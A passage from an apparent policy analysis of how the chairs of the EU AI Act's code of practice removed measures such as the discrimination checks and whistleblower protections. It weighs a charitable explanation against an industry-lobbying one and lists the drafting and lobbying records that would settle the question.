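A measure may belong in a voluntary code even if it goes beyond the Act, provided that the text makes clear which commitments the law requires. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that a code can support best practice and let companies volunteer for more than the legal minimum, as well as helping them comply with the Act. The chairs could have marked such measures as optional instead of deleting them.

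The charitable explanation works for the cuts to automated AI research, where the chairs gave a reason of principle, and to badly designed indicators. It works poorly for the promise not to punish whistleblowers, which was neither technically difficult nor expensive. It also doesn't explain why the chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible". They may have thought this was good drafting, that the companies would otherwise refuse to sign, or both.

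### The records that could settle it

The most useful missing records are the minutes of the provider workshops, especially the workshop held in the week of 20 January 2025, between the second and third drafts. If providers asked there for discrimination to become optional and a chair agreed to look at it, the privileged-access explanation would be much stronger. If the subject never came up, supporters of that explanation would need evidence from other meetings.

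The full written submissions would show who else wanted each change and what "all categories of stakeholders" disliked about the dataset checks. If academics and small firms had also objected to the indicators, the companies' role would look smaller. Some participants have published their responses, as the trade association ACT (2024) did for the first draft, but they may not be typical.

National lobbying records fill a few of the gaps. The Bundestag lobby register lists a 102-page document that Google's subsidiary sent to Germany's economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due. Comparing this document line by line with the third draft would give a much fuller measure of preference attainment than the short summary can, but it would not show whether the chairs acted on the document.

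Answering this question would require the chairs' dated working drafts and any legal advice they received. If a January draft already omitted discrimination, neither Kaplan's speech nor the Paris summit could have caused its removal. If it disappeared in late February without any new legal advice, the charitable explanation would be hard to defend. The text of the American letter would show whether it named specific measures, and the drafts circulated between April and July would show which of those measures changed after it arrived.
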